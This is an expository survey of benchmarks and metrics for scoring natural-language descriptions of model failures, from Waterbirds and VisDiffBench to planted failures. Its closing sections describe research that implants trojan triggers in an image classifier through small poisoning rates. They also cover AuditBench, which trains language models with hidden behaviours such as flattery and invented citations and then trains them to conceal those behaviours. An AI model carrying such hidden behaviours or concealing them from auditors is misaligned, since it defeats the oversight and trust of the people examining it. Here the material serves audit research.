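# Scoring natural-language descriptions of model failures: benchmarks and metrics

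## What a failure description is and what a score should measure

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers usually summarize its quality as the share of test pictures it labels correctly. This average can hide large differences between kinds of picture. A model that is right 90% of the time may be almost always right on common kinds and right only slightly more than half the time on a rare kind. A failure description is a sentence or phrase that names a group of inputs and claims that the model does worse on it than usual, for example "it misclassifies waterbirds photographed on land". Automated tools now write many of these descriptions. Scoring them is a separate problem, because a fluent description may be false, or true but useless.

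The waterbird example comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which combined photographs of birds with new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group. The background is a spurious attribute, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not define it. A network that uses water to identify waterbirds is right on most of the training images but fails when the background does not match the bird. This failure did not show in the training accuracy, which was at least 99.9% for every group because the network had memorised even the rare images. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example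 of the same pattern, in which models detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. Such models often err on patients who have no drain yet, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

The Waterbirds figures date from 2019 and come from networks trained for a single task, but large models trained on broad data still had the problem in 2025. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions about pictures in which a spurious attribute misleads the model. For example, an umbrella prompts the answer "rainy" although the sun is plainly out. They tested 15 vision-language models, including GPT-4o and o3. None scored above 37.9%, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, while the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Every question was selected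 through an error by GPT-4o, which exaggerates the gap. But on newly generated pictures with the same attributes, the best model scored only 51%, and every model scored at least 30 points lower than it did on the ordinary questions.

The inputs in a group don't have to share a visible feature. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups problems by the skill they require, and reports that GPT-4o mini, a language model from 2024, solved 75.1% of problems on combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometric figures.

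Most tools for describing errors propose candidate descriptions from a few samples and then rank them on more. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, showed the language model GPT-3 five samples from each of two collections of text and asked it how they differed. They repeated this with other samples until they had 60 candidates, had a second model check each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and kept the best five. The same method can describe failures if the first collection contains inputs that a model got wrong and the second contains inputs that it got right. Domino, a tool by Eyuboglu and colleagues, instead clusters images in a numerical space shared by images and text, then looks for words close to each cluster. The ranking step matters because a description proposed from ten texts may reflect a quirk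 of just one of them. Even a top-ranked description is still only a candidate. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), an audit method for language models, explicitly lists the output of one such search as candidate subgroups, not confirmed findings.

### A description as a yes/no question

To score a failure description, we need to know which inputs it is about. The description is usually treated as a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of each example. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example "mentions about family", which is true of "My daughter loves me" and false of "I'm going to school". They write T(h, x) for the certainty, between 0 and 1, that description h is true of example x, and they estimate it by averaging the answers of three crowdworkers. The inputs for which the description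 is true form a group, which many papers call a slice. Once we know which inputs are in the group, much of the remaining work is counting.

The predicate form excludes many sentences that a language model would naturally write. GPT-3 tended to complete the 2022 prompt with something like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and the second can't be checked against a single text because it describes a whole collection. Zhong and colleagues therefore cut each completion off at the first comma or full stop. The form also doesn't specify who should judge whether a predicate is true of a text. Crowdworkers can judge whether a review mentions legroom, but the 2023 paper concedes that judging whether a patient's report mentions psychedelics requires medical training.

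A failure description makes a claim about the model as well as about which inputs fit the description. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, define a sentence as describing a failure if the model's average performance on the images that fit it is below the overall average by more than a user-set margin, β. "A bird on a branch" may be a clear description and still pick out images that the classifier handles well.

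### Precision, coverage, novelty and verifiability

In an invented example, a classifier sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. It makes 100 errors on 1,000 test images, so its accuracy is 90%. Of those images, 100 show waterbirds on land, and the classifier gets 40 of them wrong, so its accuracy on that group is 60%. It makes the other 60 errors on the remaining 900 images, where its accuracy is 93.3%. A tool inspects the results and returns five descriptions, one of which is "a waterbird photographed on land".

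Precision is the share of the tool's descriptions that are correct. If the model does worse on four of the five groups, precision is 80%. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead apply the word to images, as the share of the ten top-ranked images in a discovered group that belong to the true one. Coverage is the share of the known failures, or of the model's errors, that the descriptions account for; the waterbird description alone accounts for 40 errors in 100. Novelty is how much a description adds to what its reader already knew. It is close to nil for a researcher who has read Sagawa and colleagues, but a park ranger who has just bought the classifier may learn a good deal. Verifiability is the extent to which two people who sort the 1,000 images separately would pick out the same hundred. They would mostly agree on the waterbird group, though they might differ over a duck on a muddy bank. If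 the description were "a confusing scene", they would disagree constantly, and an accuracy figure for that group would be meaningless.

These qualities pull against one another, as two further descriptions make plain.

| Description | Images that fit | Errors among them | Accuracy | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photograph" | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 100% |
| "a waterbird photographed on land" | 100 | 40 | 60% | 40% |
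| "a waterbird on land beside a red boat" | 4 | 4 | 0% | 4% |

"A photograph" covers every error, and anyone can verify it, yet it tells the developers nothing. The red boat has the worst accuracy in the table and explains almost none of the errors; with four images, it may well be an accident. Data miners met this trade-off long before language models did. *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) describes a measure called weighted relative accuracy, which multiplies the size of a group by how unusual it is. Applied to errors it reads

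p(group) × [p(error | group) − p(error)].

For "a photograph" this comes to 1 × (0.10 − 0.10) = 0. For waterbirds on land it is 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.03, and for the red boat it is 0.004 × (1.00 − 0.10) = 0.0036. The 100 images of waterbirds on land contain 40 errors, while a random 100 images would contain 10, and the 30 extra errors amount to 3% of the test set. The measure weighs all errors equally, which would be a poor choice for the X-rays, where a few missed cases may matter more than a large group of harmless mistakes.

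A tool can also distort its score through the number of descriptions it returns. If it returns only its safest description, it may reach 100% precision while leaving most failures unmentioned. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) shows this effect in a neighbouring field, generating text from data records, where the evaluators had a complete list of the facts that mattered. In the Portuguese test, the most precise model, grok-4.3, came last once the score also counted how many of those facts the text included, and an explicit instruction to state every supportable fact did not close the gap. The opposite trick is to return many very narrow descriptions. Zeng and colleagues guard against this by capping the number of descriptions near the number of true weaknesses, and they ask that each description be neither too specific nor too generic.

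Unlike the rest, novelty cannot be computed from counts over the 1,000 images. *Cube Interestingness* (2022) reviews older work on what makes a pattern in data interesting, and separates criteria that depend only on the data, such as coverage, from those that also depend on the user. In its terms, a novel pattern is new to the user and contradicts nothing the user knows, while a surprising one contradicts an expectation. The same waterbird sentence would be novel to the ranger and surprising to an engineer who believed that last month's retraining had stopped the model from relying on backgrounds. Scoring a tool on precision alone encourages it to repeat failures that everyone knows, since those are the safest to report.

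### Scoring with and without an answer key

When the right description is known beforehand, an evaluator can use it as a reference and score each generated description by whether it matches wholly, partly or not at all. For example, the evaluator might compare "seabirds standing on grass" with the reference "waterbirds on land". Zhong and colleagues used this method in 2022 on 54 text classification tasks for which people had already written descriptions of the positive class. They read the system's five best descriptions for each task. Their strongest system produced at least one description with the same or nearly the same meaning as the human-written one in 76% of tasks, compared with 7% for a smaller GPT-3 with neither extra training nor ranking.

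Reference-free scoring checks the description against data instead of against a known answer. The evaluator gathers images that fit the description, preferably ones the tool never saw, and compares the model's accuracy on them with its average accuracy. The difference is the performance gap, which is 30 points for the waterbirds on land.

Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that an ordinary answer key isn't possible for open-ended discovery. People run a discovery tool to learn what they don't already know, but a key written in advance contains only what somebody has already found. Suppose 25 of the bird classifier's other 60 errors fall on 100 images taken at dusk. Accuracy on those images is 75%, so a tool that reports dusk has found a real failure, but its answer would count as wrong under a key that lists only waterbirds on land. There is also usually more than one right answer. In a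 comparison of good and bad airline reviews, a description about hidden fees and another about charges for carry-on bags may both be true and useful. Even on the 54 tasks with human answers, some of the system's descriptions separated the two classes better than the human ones.

One way around this difficulty is to construct cases where the answer is known. Zhong and colleagues built SynD5, which contains pairs of synthetic text collections with a planted difference, alongside a set of 675 real problems with no answer key. VisDiffBench serves a similar purpose for sets of images. A trained model may have failures besides the one under test, so Eyuboglu and colleagues also included simulated models whose other errors are random, which leaves little else for a tool to find.

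References are still needed only to measure how completely a list covers a model's weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this reliably without already knowing the weaknesses, so for this test they invent results for a hypothetical model whose weaknesses they choose. In the bird example, a reference-free count shows that 60 errors remain unexplained, but not whether they belong to one undiscovered group, to five, or to none. The drawback of using a reference is that a tool gets credit only for failures already on record. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to benchmarks of known failing groups.

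For years researchers did neither kind of scoring. In the work that Johnson and colleagues survey, a tool's developers typically looked at the top three, five or ten images in each group, named what the images had in common, and in most cases did not check whether the model did worse on other images that fitted the name. The weakness of this procedure is that a tool selects images largely because the model failed on them. Twenty errors may all show birds on branches while the model labels hundreds of other birds on branches correctly. When Johnson and colleagues asked 15 people to describe groups of images and then tested the descriptions on new images, they found no significant association between how many of the displayed images fitted a description and whether the description was correct.

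Quantitative tests began in about 2022. Eyuboglu and colleagues found no existing framework for measuring such tools, so they assembled 1,235 test settings with known failing groups. Their tool, Domino, identified 36% of the groups and gave the group's exact name in 35% of settings. As of 2024, much of the work on explaining model errors in words had not assessed the sentences quantitatively. Csurka and colleagues wrote that year that no earlier work had done so, which is too strong given Domino's naming score. Evaluation methods still vary. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares discovered groups with known ones, while *GH-ESD* (2025) treats each proposed group as a hypothesis and tests it statistically. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches for language model failures, uses human ratings of the failures it reports and a count of those that existing benchmarks had missed.

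## Building paired sets with a known difference

An evaluator can know the right answer in advance by choosing a difference, such as dogs versus cats, and collecting two sets of examples that differ in that way. A system receives both sets without labels and has to state in words what is more often true of the first set than of the second. The evaluator's original phrase, "dogs", serves as the reference. The exercise isolates the ability to compare two sets of examples and name what separates them, which most description tools depend on. It doesn't test a classifier, so there are no errors to describe.

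Two sets of real examples never differ in only one respect. Photographs of dogs probably contain more leashes and lawns than photographs of cats, so a system that answers "animals outdoors" may be right about the images but marked wrong because its answer doesn't match the answer key. Most benchmark builders try to keep such extra differences out, but in 2023 Zhong and colleagues deliberately added a second difference and told the system which kind to look for.

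### Text with a distractor

Their benchmark, SynD5, consists of 300 problems. They listed 14 topics, 9 genres and 7 languages, and had GPT-4 and Claude write 54,000 texts, each with a random topic, genre and language, such as a rap in French about a sports team recruiting athletes. For each problem, they then picked two of the three dimensions at random, one as the goal-relevant dimension, which the user asks about, and the other as the distractor.

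Suppose the user asks about topic, and language is the distractor. All ten texts in corpus A are in English and all ten in corpus B are in French. The difference in topic can be less consistent, with 60%, 80% or 100% of the texts in A about sports and the same share of B about art. The reference answer is "is sports-related". The answer "is in English" counts as wrong, even though it is true and easier to notice.

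Zhong and colleagues kept the two steps of their 2022 method, in which a proposer lists hypotheses and a validator checks them. The validator is a smaller language model trained on crowdworkers' judgments. It estimates each hypothesis's validity, which is how much more often the hypothesis is true of texts in A than of texts in B. Validity is 1 for a hypothesis that fits every text in A and none in B, and 0 for one that fits both equally often. To see what the goal and the validator each contributed, they removed one or both. Without the goal, they prompted the proposer only to describe how A differs from B, and without the validator, the system returned one of the proposer's hypotheses at random.

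| Proposer | Goal and validator | Validator only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (a GPT-3 model) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27% | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

These results are for models from 2022 and 2023, and are now useful mainly for the pattern across the columns. The validator cannot distinguish a distractor from a relevant difference. If six of the ten English texts are about sports, "is in English" has a validity of 1 and "is sports-related" has a validity of at most 0.6, so ranking by validity alone favours the wrong answer. Only the goal steers the proposer away from language. But the goal alone helps little, because a hypothesis picked at random from a list about topics will usually name the wrong topic.

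Even the best score, 27%, looks poor, partly because the marking was strict. The planted topics were narrow, and a system that answered "sports" where the key said "a sports team recruiting athletes" got no credit. When Zhong and colleagues also accepted answers similar to the reference, GPT-4 with the goal and validator rose to 53%. They then repeated the experiment with New York Times articles, using nine topics and ten locations as the two dimensions. GPT-4 scored 55% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 61%, by the same method that had given both 27%. Labels such as "politics" and "arts" are probably easier to match exactly, and a location distracts less than a foreign language does. The goal and the validator helped in every version, so the benchmark is good for comparing variants of a system, but its absolute scores depend heavily on how the builders worded the answers.

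A difference in language is a crude but useful distractor, because it exposes methods that report whatever separates the two sets. Zhong and colleagues tried naive Bayes, which finds the words most typical of each corpus, on an English and a German corpus that differed in topic. It returned "the" and its German equivalent, "die". In data from a real model, the competing differences would be less obvious. For example, the photographs that a bird classifier gets wrong might come mostly from one camera, and a user would be unlikely to think of ruling that out when stating the goal.

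### Images from a search engine

Zhu, Liang and Zou published GSCLIP, an early system of this kind for images, in 2022. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one numerical space so that a picture lies close to its caption. GSCLIP retrieves the best-fitting phrases from a bank written in advance, so it can't name a difference that isn't in the bank. They evaluated it on MetaShift, a collection of image subsets that differ in context. In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) thought this evaluation too limited and found significant noise in MetaShift, so they built their own benchmark.

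VisDiffBench contains 187 pairs of image sets, and 37 come from collections with a known shift. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons, origami, tattoos and other renditions of objects from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each of its 14 styles, set A holds 500 images in that style and set B holds 500 ordinary photographs from the same 200 object classes, which keeps the objects roughly constant. The name of the style is the reference. The other 23 pairs come from ImageNet*, in which an image generator has redone ordinary photographs "at dusk", "in the fog" and so on.

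Most of those differences concern style or setting. To get more variety, Dunlap and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 150 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, at three levels of difficulty. An easy pair is "dogs playing in a park" and "cats playing in a park". A medium pair contrasts SUVs with sedans on a road. Hard pairs contrast people practising yoga in the mountains with people meditating there, or men wearing Rolex watches with men wearing Omega watches. After correcting some of the difficulty levels by hand, they downloaded the top 100 Bing search results for each sentence.

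This method takes little effort, but it depends on GPT-4 and a search engine, neither of which the evaluator fully controls. GPT-4 did not always follow the instruction to vary only one thing. The published list pairs wild horses on American plains with wild zebras in African savannahs, and men playing basketball with women playing volleyball. A system that answers "men" for the second pair has found a real difference but only part of the reference. The search engine returns pictures associated with the query, which may not show what it describes. Dunlap and colleagues note that a search for "a cat to the left of a dog" often returns pictures with the cat on the right. Some of their own pairs raise the same doubt. For example, it's hard to say what a hundred pictures of "poems written in free verse" would have in common that pictures of sonnets lack.

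Three annotators looked at each pair of sets to test how much this matters. Each first wrote down the differences they saw, up to five but usually one or two, and then read the official answer. They accepted 96% of the answers as correct and 93% as the best description of the difference, but only 76% agreed with something the annotator had written independently. The labels are therefore mostly sound, and 76% is a rough guide to what an attentive person would score.

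### Why the proposers differed

Dunlap and colleagues' system, VisDiff, works in two stages like the text system. It samples 20 images from each set, and the vision-language model BLIP-2 writes a short caption for each. GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes ten differences, and the process runs three times with fresh samples. A ranker then scores every proposal on the full sets. It measures how similar each image is to the proposed phrase in CLIP's embedding space, then computes the probability that a random image from A scores higher than a random image from B. A value of 0.5 means that the phrase doesn't separate the sets.

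They compared this caption-based proposer with several alternatives, keeping the ranker fixed. A language model judged each answer against the reference and gave it 1, 0.5 or 0 points. Top-1 accuracy is the average score of the first answer in each list, and top-5 accuracy is the average of the best score among the first five. The table lists top-1 accuracy first, then top-5.

| Pairs (2023 results) | Captions (BLIP-2, then GPT-4) | Image grid (GPT-4V) | Image grid (LLaVA-1.5) | Averaged features (BLIP-2) |
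|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.28 / 0.43 | 0.12 / 0.23 |
| Medium | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.13 / 0.33 |
| Easy | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.69 |
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet* | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.68 / 0.85 |

The grid methods combined all 40 images into a single picture, four rows by ten columns, and had a vision-language model compare the top half with the bottom half. At that size a dog is still recognizable, but the filling of a piece of sushi is only a few pixels. Dunlap and colleagues use this loss of detail to explain why GPT-4V beat the caption-based method on the easy pairs but fell behind on the hard ones. Captions can also lose detail, and in one of VisDiff's failures they were too generic to distinguish buttercream cupcakes from fondant ones.

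The feature method averages the image embeddings in each set, subtracts one average from the other, and uses BLIP-2 to put the result into words. This makes sense when set A has something that set B lacks, since subtracting ordinary images from clip art leaves roughly "clip art", but not when the sets differ the way cats and dogs do. The method therefore did fairly well on ImageNet-R and ImageNet*, where most pairs are of the first kind, and very poorly on the sentence pairs, which are mostly of the second. A benchmark made only of style changes would not have revealed this weakness.

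The ranker mattered as much as the proposer. Without any ranking, VisDiff scored 0.54 at top-1 and 0.68 at top-5 on the hard pairs. The CLIP ranker raised these to 0.61 and 0.80. Two other rankers, which asked a model a yes/no question about each image or caption, scored only 0.38 and 0.31 at top-1, well below the score without ranking. A yes/no answer can't distinguish a strong fit from a weak one, and Dunlap and colleagues attribute CLIP's success mainly to its continuous score. However, a few images that match a phrase very closely can inflate its CLIP score. When comparing flying birds with flying aeroplanes, the CLIP ranker placed "images of seagulls in flight" above the more accurate "birds in flight" for this reason.

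### Scores since 2025

Scores on VisDiffBench have risen slightly. In *ImageSet2Text*, Riccio, Galati and colleagues (2025) used a system that describes each set separately and at length, checking each claim against all the images. They then gave these descriptions to VisDiff in place of the short captions. On the hard pairs, top-1 accuracy was 0.66 and top-5 accuracy was 0.82. The hard split has only 50 pairs, so the five-point gain in top-1 accuracy amounts to two or three more correct answers. On the easy pairs, top-5 accuracy stayed at 0.99, which leaves almost no room to improve.

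A newer benchmark makes the task harder by staying within one domain. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, found few road scenes in VisDiffBench or MetaShift and built AD-Diff Bench from 320 pairs of sets. Both sets in a pair show the same category of object, such as pedestrians or large vehicles, so the category is never the difference to be described. For 180 pairs they took images from Bing, as Dunlap and colleagues had, but discarded pairs that did not show the intended difference or prominently showed another. The other 140 pairs use patches cut from the camera images of three driving datasets. For 60 of these, the datasets' own annotations determine which patches go into each set. For the remaining 80, set A contains the 100 patches that CLIP places closest to a keyword, and set B is a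 random sample of the same category.

Truetsch and colleagues retested the three kinds of proposer with Qwen3-VL, a recent open-weight vision-language model. On the search-engine pairs, the image-based proposer reached 0.73 at top-1 and the caption-based one 0.70. On the annotated driving patches, the caption-based proposer led by 0.60 to 0.56. Captions no longer have the advantage they had on hard pairs in 2023, probably because current models accept many separate images, so researchers don't have to shrink forty of them into a grid. The feature method was still far behind, at 0.33 on the search-engine pairs and 0.20 on the driving patches.

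The driving patches are harder because many are blurred, dark or small, and because the annotations record distinctions that people find difficult, such as between a parked car and a stopped car with its driver inside. But sorting by annotation avoids the search engine's mistakes. It also avoids a problem with sorting by CLIP. The ranker in these tests, SigLIP 2, also scores an image by its closeness to a phrase, so it may find the planted keyword partly because a similar score selected the images. On the CLIP-sorted pairs, the image-based system with a ranker beat a version without one by 15 points at top-1, compared with 3 points on the annotated pairs. Truetsch and colleagues attribute the difference to the cleaner sets in the annotated split, and the two explanations could both be true.

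The best systems in these papers still miss the planted difference on the first try in at least a third of difficult pairs. Scores were 0.59 on the hard search-engine pairs of AD-Diff Bench and 0.61 and 0.66 on the hard part of VisDiffBench, though these numbers are not strictly comparable because the pairs differ. They are also not an upper limit for 2026, since Truetsch and colleagues used only open-weight models and their Qwen3-VL is mid-sized.

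Two other benchmarks compare single images instead of sets, but their designs would also work for sets. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) has the model choose the correct difference from among plausible wrong ones, which removes the need for a judge. *DiffSpot* (2026), which covers web interfaces, includes 500 pairs with no difference to count how often a model reports one anyway.

### How clear the planted difference should be

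In most of these pairs, the reference description is true of nearly every example in one set and almost none in the other. Differences in real data are rarely this clear-cut, and evaluators have two ways to make a benchmark's differences less clear-cut to match.

Dunlap and colleagues swapped images between the two sets and used purity to measure how separate the sets remained. At 100% purity no images are swapped, and at 0% half are, which leaves the sets statistically identical. At a purity of p, the share of images swapped is (1 − p)/2. At 40% purity, 30% of the images are swapped, so the reference is true of 70% of set A and 30% of set B. VisDiff's top-1 accuracy on the hard pairs fell from 63% at full purity to 49% at 40% purity.

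Truetsch and colleagues also diluted both sets with images that do not fit the reference. Dilution imitates a difference that is rare even where it occurs. For example, if pink cars suddenly became fashionable, most cars would still not be pink. Accuracy held steady as concentration, the share of original images in each set, decreased to about one half. Below that, accuracy fell quickly.

Purity and concentration both equal the validity of the reference, provided that the original sets were clean. At 40% purity, the reference is true of 70% of A and 30% of B, so its validity is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. At 40% concentration, it is true of 40% of A and nothing in B, so its validity is again 0.40. This would explain why Truetsch and colleagues found that purity and concentration affected accuracy in much the same way, with a plateau down to about 0.5 and a steep drop below it.

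Set size interacts with this because the proposer reads only a sample. In VisDiff, giving GPT-4 more than 20 captions per set made the results worse, probably because details get lost in a long prompt. Truetsch and colleagues also drew 20 images from each set in each of three rounds. If the planted difference appears in 1% of set A, there is about a 55% chance (0.99^60) that none of the 60 sampled images shows it. Even a ranker that scans all 8,000 images in the largest sets can't select the right phrase if the proposer never suggests it. Rare cases may matter most for safety. In one of the driving datasets, 42 of 784,444 annotated vehicles are ambulances, or roughly one in 19,000. None of the systems could reliably name differences at very low concentrations.

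Fully shuffled sets have a purity of zero, so there is no difference to find, and VisDiff's accuracy on them fell to almost zero. But when Truetsch and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 100 images from each set and asked it to propose and rank differences in a single step, it still named the original difference in 35% of cases. They argue that both shuffled sets contain the same two visible clusters, such as people with hats and people without, and that the model reports the difference between the clusters as a difference between the sets. The benchmark scores these false reports as correct, so an accuracy figure from a heavily shuffled benchmark needs a control with no difference, like the one in *DiffSpot*.

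### From a difference to a failure

In 2024, Csurka and colleagues raised the main objection to using such benchmarks for failure descriptions. They wrote that scoring VisDiff's answer against a reference can establish whether the difference between the sets is correct, but not whether it is related to a model's failures. This is true of VisDiffBench as it stands, since telling salmon from tuna reveals nothing about any classifier.

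The objection loses much of its force once the two sets are a model's errors and its correct answers. In the invented bird example, "a waterbird photographed on land" is true of 40% of the errors and of 60 in 900, or 6.7%, of the correct answers. Errors and waterbirds on land each make up a tenth of the images. By Bayes' rule, the error rate on the described group is

p(error | description) = p(error) × p(description | error) / p(description) = 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.10 = 0.40.

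When a description is true of a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers, the last fraction exceeds 1, and the model does worse than average on the described group. Correctly naming a difference between the two sets is therefore the same as naming a group on which the model underperforms, at least on these images.

A correct description can still leave the size and cause of the accuracy shortfall unknown. Dunlap and colleagues ran VisDiff on ImageNet photographs that two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, had both misclassified, using correctly classified photographs as the comparison. One of the two top descriptions was "people interacting with objects". To check it, they used an object detector to find images with people, and considered only classes in which about half the images had people. ResNet-50 was right on 67.2% of the images with people and 70.0% of those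 without, and ResNet-101 on 68.8% and 72.3%. The description points to a real but small weakness. Under Csurka and colleagues' definition, a user who set the margin β at five points would not count it as a failure.

The comparison also doesn't show that the people cause the errors. Photographs with people in them may also be more cluttered, or show the object smaller and partly hidden. Zhong and colleagues make the same point about text. In their data, women's accounts of happy moments mention children and family more often than men's do, but women may mention other people of every kind more often. Csurka and colleagues' criterion has the same limitation, since a low average on a group doesn't show why it is low. To find the cause, an evaluator has to change only the suspected attribute in the image, or start from a model that someone trained to fail for a known reason.

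In the bird example, the waterbird description has a validity of 0.40 − 0.067, or about 0.33, even though the failure is severe and accounts for two in five errors. That is below the level of about one half at which accuracy began to fall in the tests with muddied sets. A system's score on clean pairs therefore probably overstates how well it would do on a classifier's real mistakes, and its score at a purity or concentration of about 0.3 is a better guide.

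## Building models with a known failure

A stronger test puts the failure into the model as well as the data, so that a description tool has real classifier errors to describe and the evaluator knows what caused them. In the bird example, an evaluator might relabel every training photograph of a waterbird at dusk as "landbird". A network trained on these labels should misclassify waterbirds at dusk and classify them correctly at other times. The evaluator confirms this on correctly labelled photographs and checks that the network hasn't become worse at anything else. The tool then gets the network and a set of test photographs, and the evaluator compares the tool's descriptions with the reference, "waterbirds at dusk".

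Each step can go wrong. The training may fail to produce the intended failure, or it may produce others that nobody planned.

### Choosing the failure and training it in

For their 2022 framework, Eyuboglu and colleagues modelled the planted failures on 13 published cases, which they sorted by cause. In some cases, a group is rare in the training data, as African American speakers were in the recordings used to train several speech recognition systems. Other cases involve a spurious attribute, such as mascara in close-up photographs of eyes, which models may have used to tell women from men. Labels can also be wrong unusually often for one group, for example when annotators from one country label another country's street signs.

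They recreated these causes by resampling or relabelling existing data. For a rare group, they cut a subclass down to between 1% and 10% of its class. For a spurious attribute, they chose examples so that the attribute correlated with the label at 0.2 to 0.8. For a mislabelled group, they gave 1% to 30% of its members the wrong label. They then trained a new network on each altered dataset. Of the 1,235 settings with trained networks, 984 use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity. Spurious attributes account for 706 of the settings, so an average over all of them mostly reflects that cause.

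*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces SpotCheck, a benchmark in which a network predicts whether an image contains a square. The images are computer-drawn squares, rectangles, circles and text, because it is impossible to know every weakness of a model with real photographs. Each model has one to three planted failures, called blind spots. Each blind spot is defined by five to seven features, for example a speckled background with a striped orange square and some text. During training, every image in a blind spot has the wrong label, a method Plumb and colleagues chose because it produced the intended failures most reliably.

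Each planted answer must also be the only right one. Suppose every square is orange or blue, and a model fails on all orange squares and on striped blue squares. The same images can be described as all striped squares and plain orange squares. A tool that returned the second list would be right about the model but would score zero under a strict comparison with the first. SpotCheck avoids this by requiring any two blind spots in a model to differ in at least two features. Benchmarks that plant a single failure also avoid this particular ambiguity, but real models rarely have just one.

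In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues used trojans, which are bugs implanted on purpose so that a certain trigger in the input produces a certain wrong output. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 to respond to 12 triggers that people can easily recognize. Four are small patches pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network answer "bullfrog". Four are styles applied to the whole photograph, such as elephant skin, which leads to "ice cream". The other four are everyday objects already in the picture, such as a fork, which leads to "cicada". Altering one in 3,000 images for each patch or style, and about one in 1,500 for each object, was enough to implant the trojans. Half of the patches and styles work on only one class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan" but should not affect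 its labels for other classes, so a full description has to mention both the star and the wallet.

Unlike the failures in the other image benchmarks, a trojan may have no examples in ordinary test data. If no test photograph contains the green star, examining the classifier's errors will not reveal it. Casper and colleagues therefore tested tools that generate or assemble images to provoke a given wrong answer.

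Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) applied the test to language models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, inventing citations on AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The last has the form of a failure description because it consists of a group of inputs and what the model does wrong on them, although accuracy doesn't measure this kind of fault. Flattery occurs on nearly all inputs, so there is no particular group to find.

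Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, in two ways. One version learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other learned from 40,000 invented documents that reported the behaviour as a fact about the model. Many of the models described their own behaviour when asked, which would have made the test trivial. The researchers therefore trained them further to withhold it, either by imitating evasive answers or by a method called KTO, which also penalizes revealing ones. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

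### Confirming that the failure took hold

Training on bad data does not always make a model fail, so Eyuboglu and colleagues kept a setting only if the network's accuracy on the chosen group was at least 10 points below its accuracy on everything else. In SpotCheck, the networks were right on about 99% of images outside the blind spots and almost none inside them.

Plumb and colleagues had more trouble when they repeated the procedure with COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects. The task was to detect whether an animal was present, and a blind spot might be "zebras" or, more narrowly, "elephants with people". The network learned all the intended blind spots in only 65 of 90 cases. In the others, it presumably still recognized the animals despite the false labels.

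Simply discarding the failed cases would have biased the results. The more blind spots Plumb and colleagues tried to plant in a model, the less likely the narrow ones were to succeed. Narrow blind spots made up 54% of those successfully planted in models with one blind spot, but 40% in models with three. Narrow blind spots are also harder for tools to find, so models with three would have looked easier than they should. To measure the effects of number and narrowness separately, they built further sets of models in which one of the two stayed fixed.

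A model can also pass the check for the wrong reason. For example, the network trained on relabelled dusk photographs might fail only on the blurred ones. If many of them are blurred, its average accuracy on waterbirds at dusk will be low, and the evaluator will conclude that the model has the intended failure. "Blurred waterbirds at dusk" would then be the better description, but it would count as too narrow under the answer key. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their COCO models, because COCO's labels don't record every feature that might define such a subgroup.

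For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios per model to elicit its planted behaviour and had a language model score the responses. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This confirms that the behaviours are present, but gives little indication of how often an investigator would encounter them in ordinary conversation.

### Looking for failures that nobody planted

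Implanting the trojans lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points. The loss is modest, but some of the additional errors may form groups separate from the failures the trojans cause.

A fault in AuditBench's training data caused a serious side effect of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of investigations for behaviours they had not planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the model under investigation finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these models had been trained with KTO, and a bug in the KTO data had put a user's message in place of the model's answer in an average of 11.2% of the training pairs. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for this fault fell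 from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

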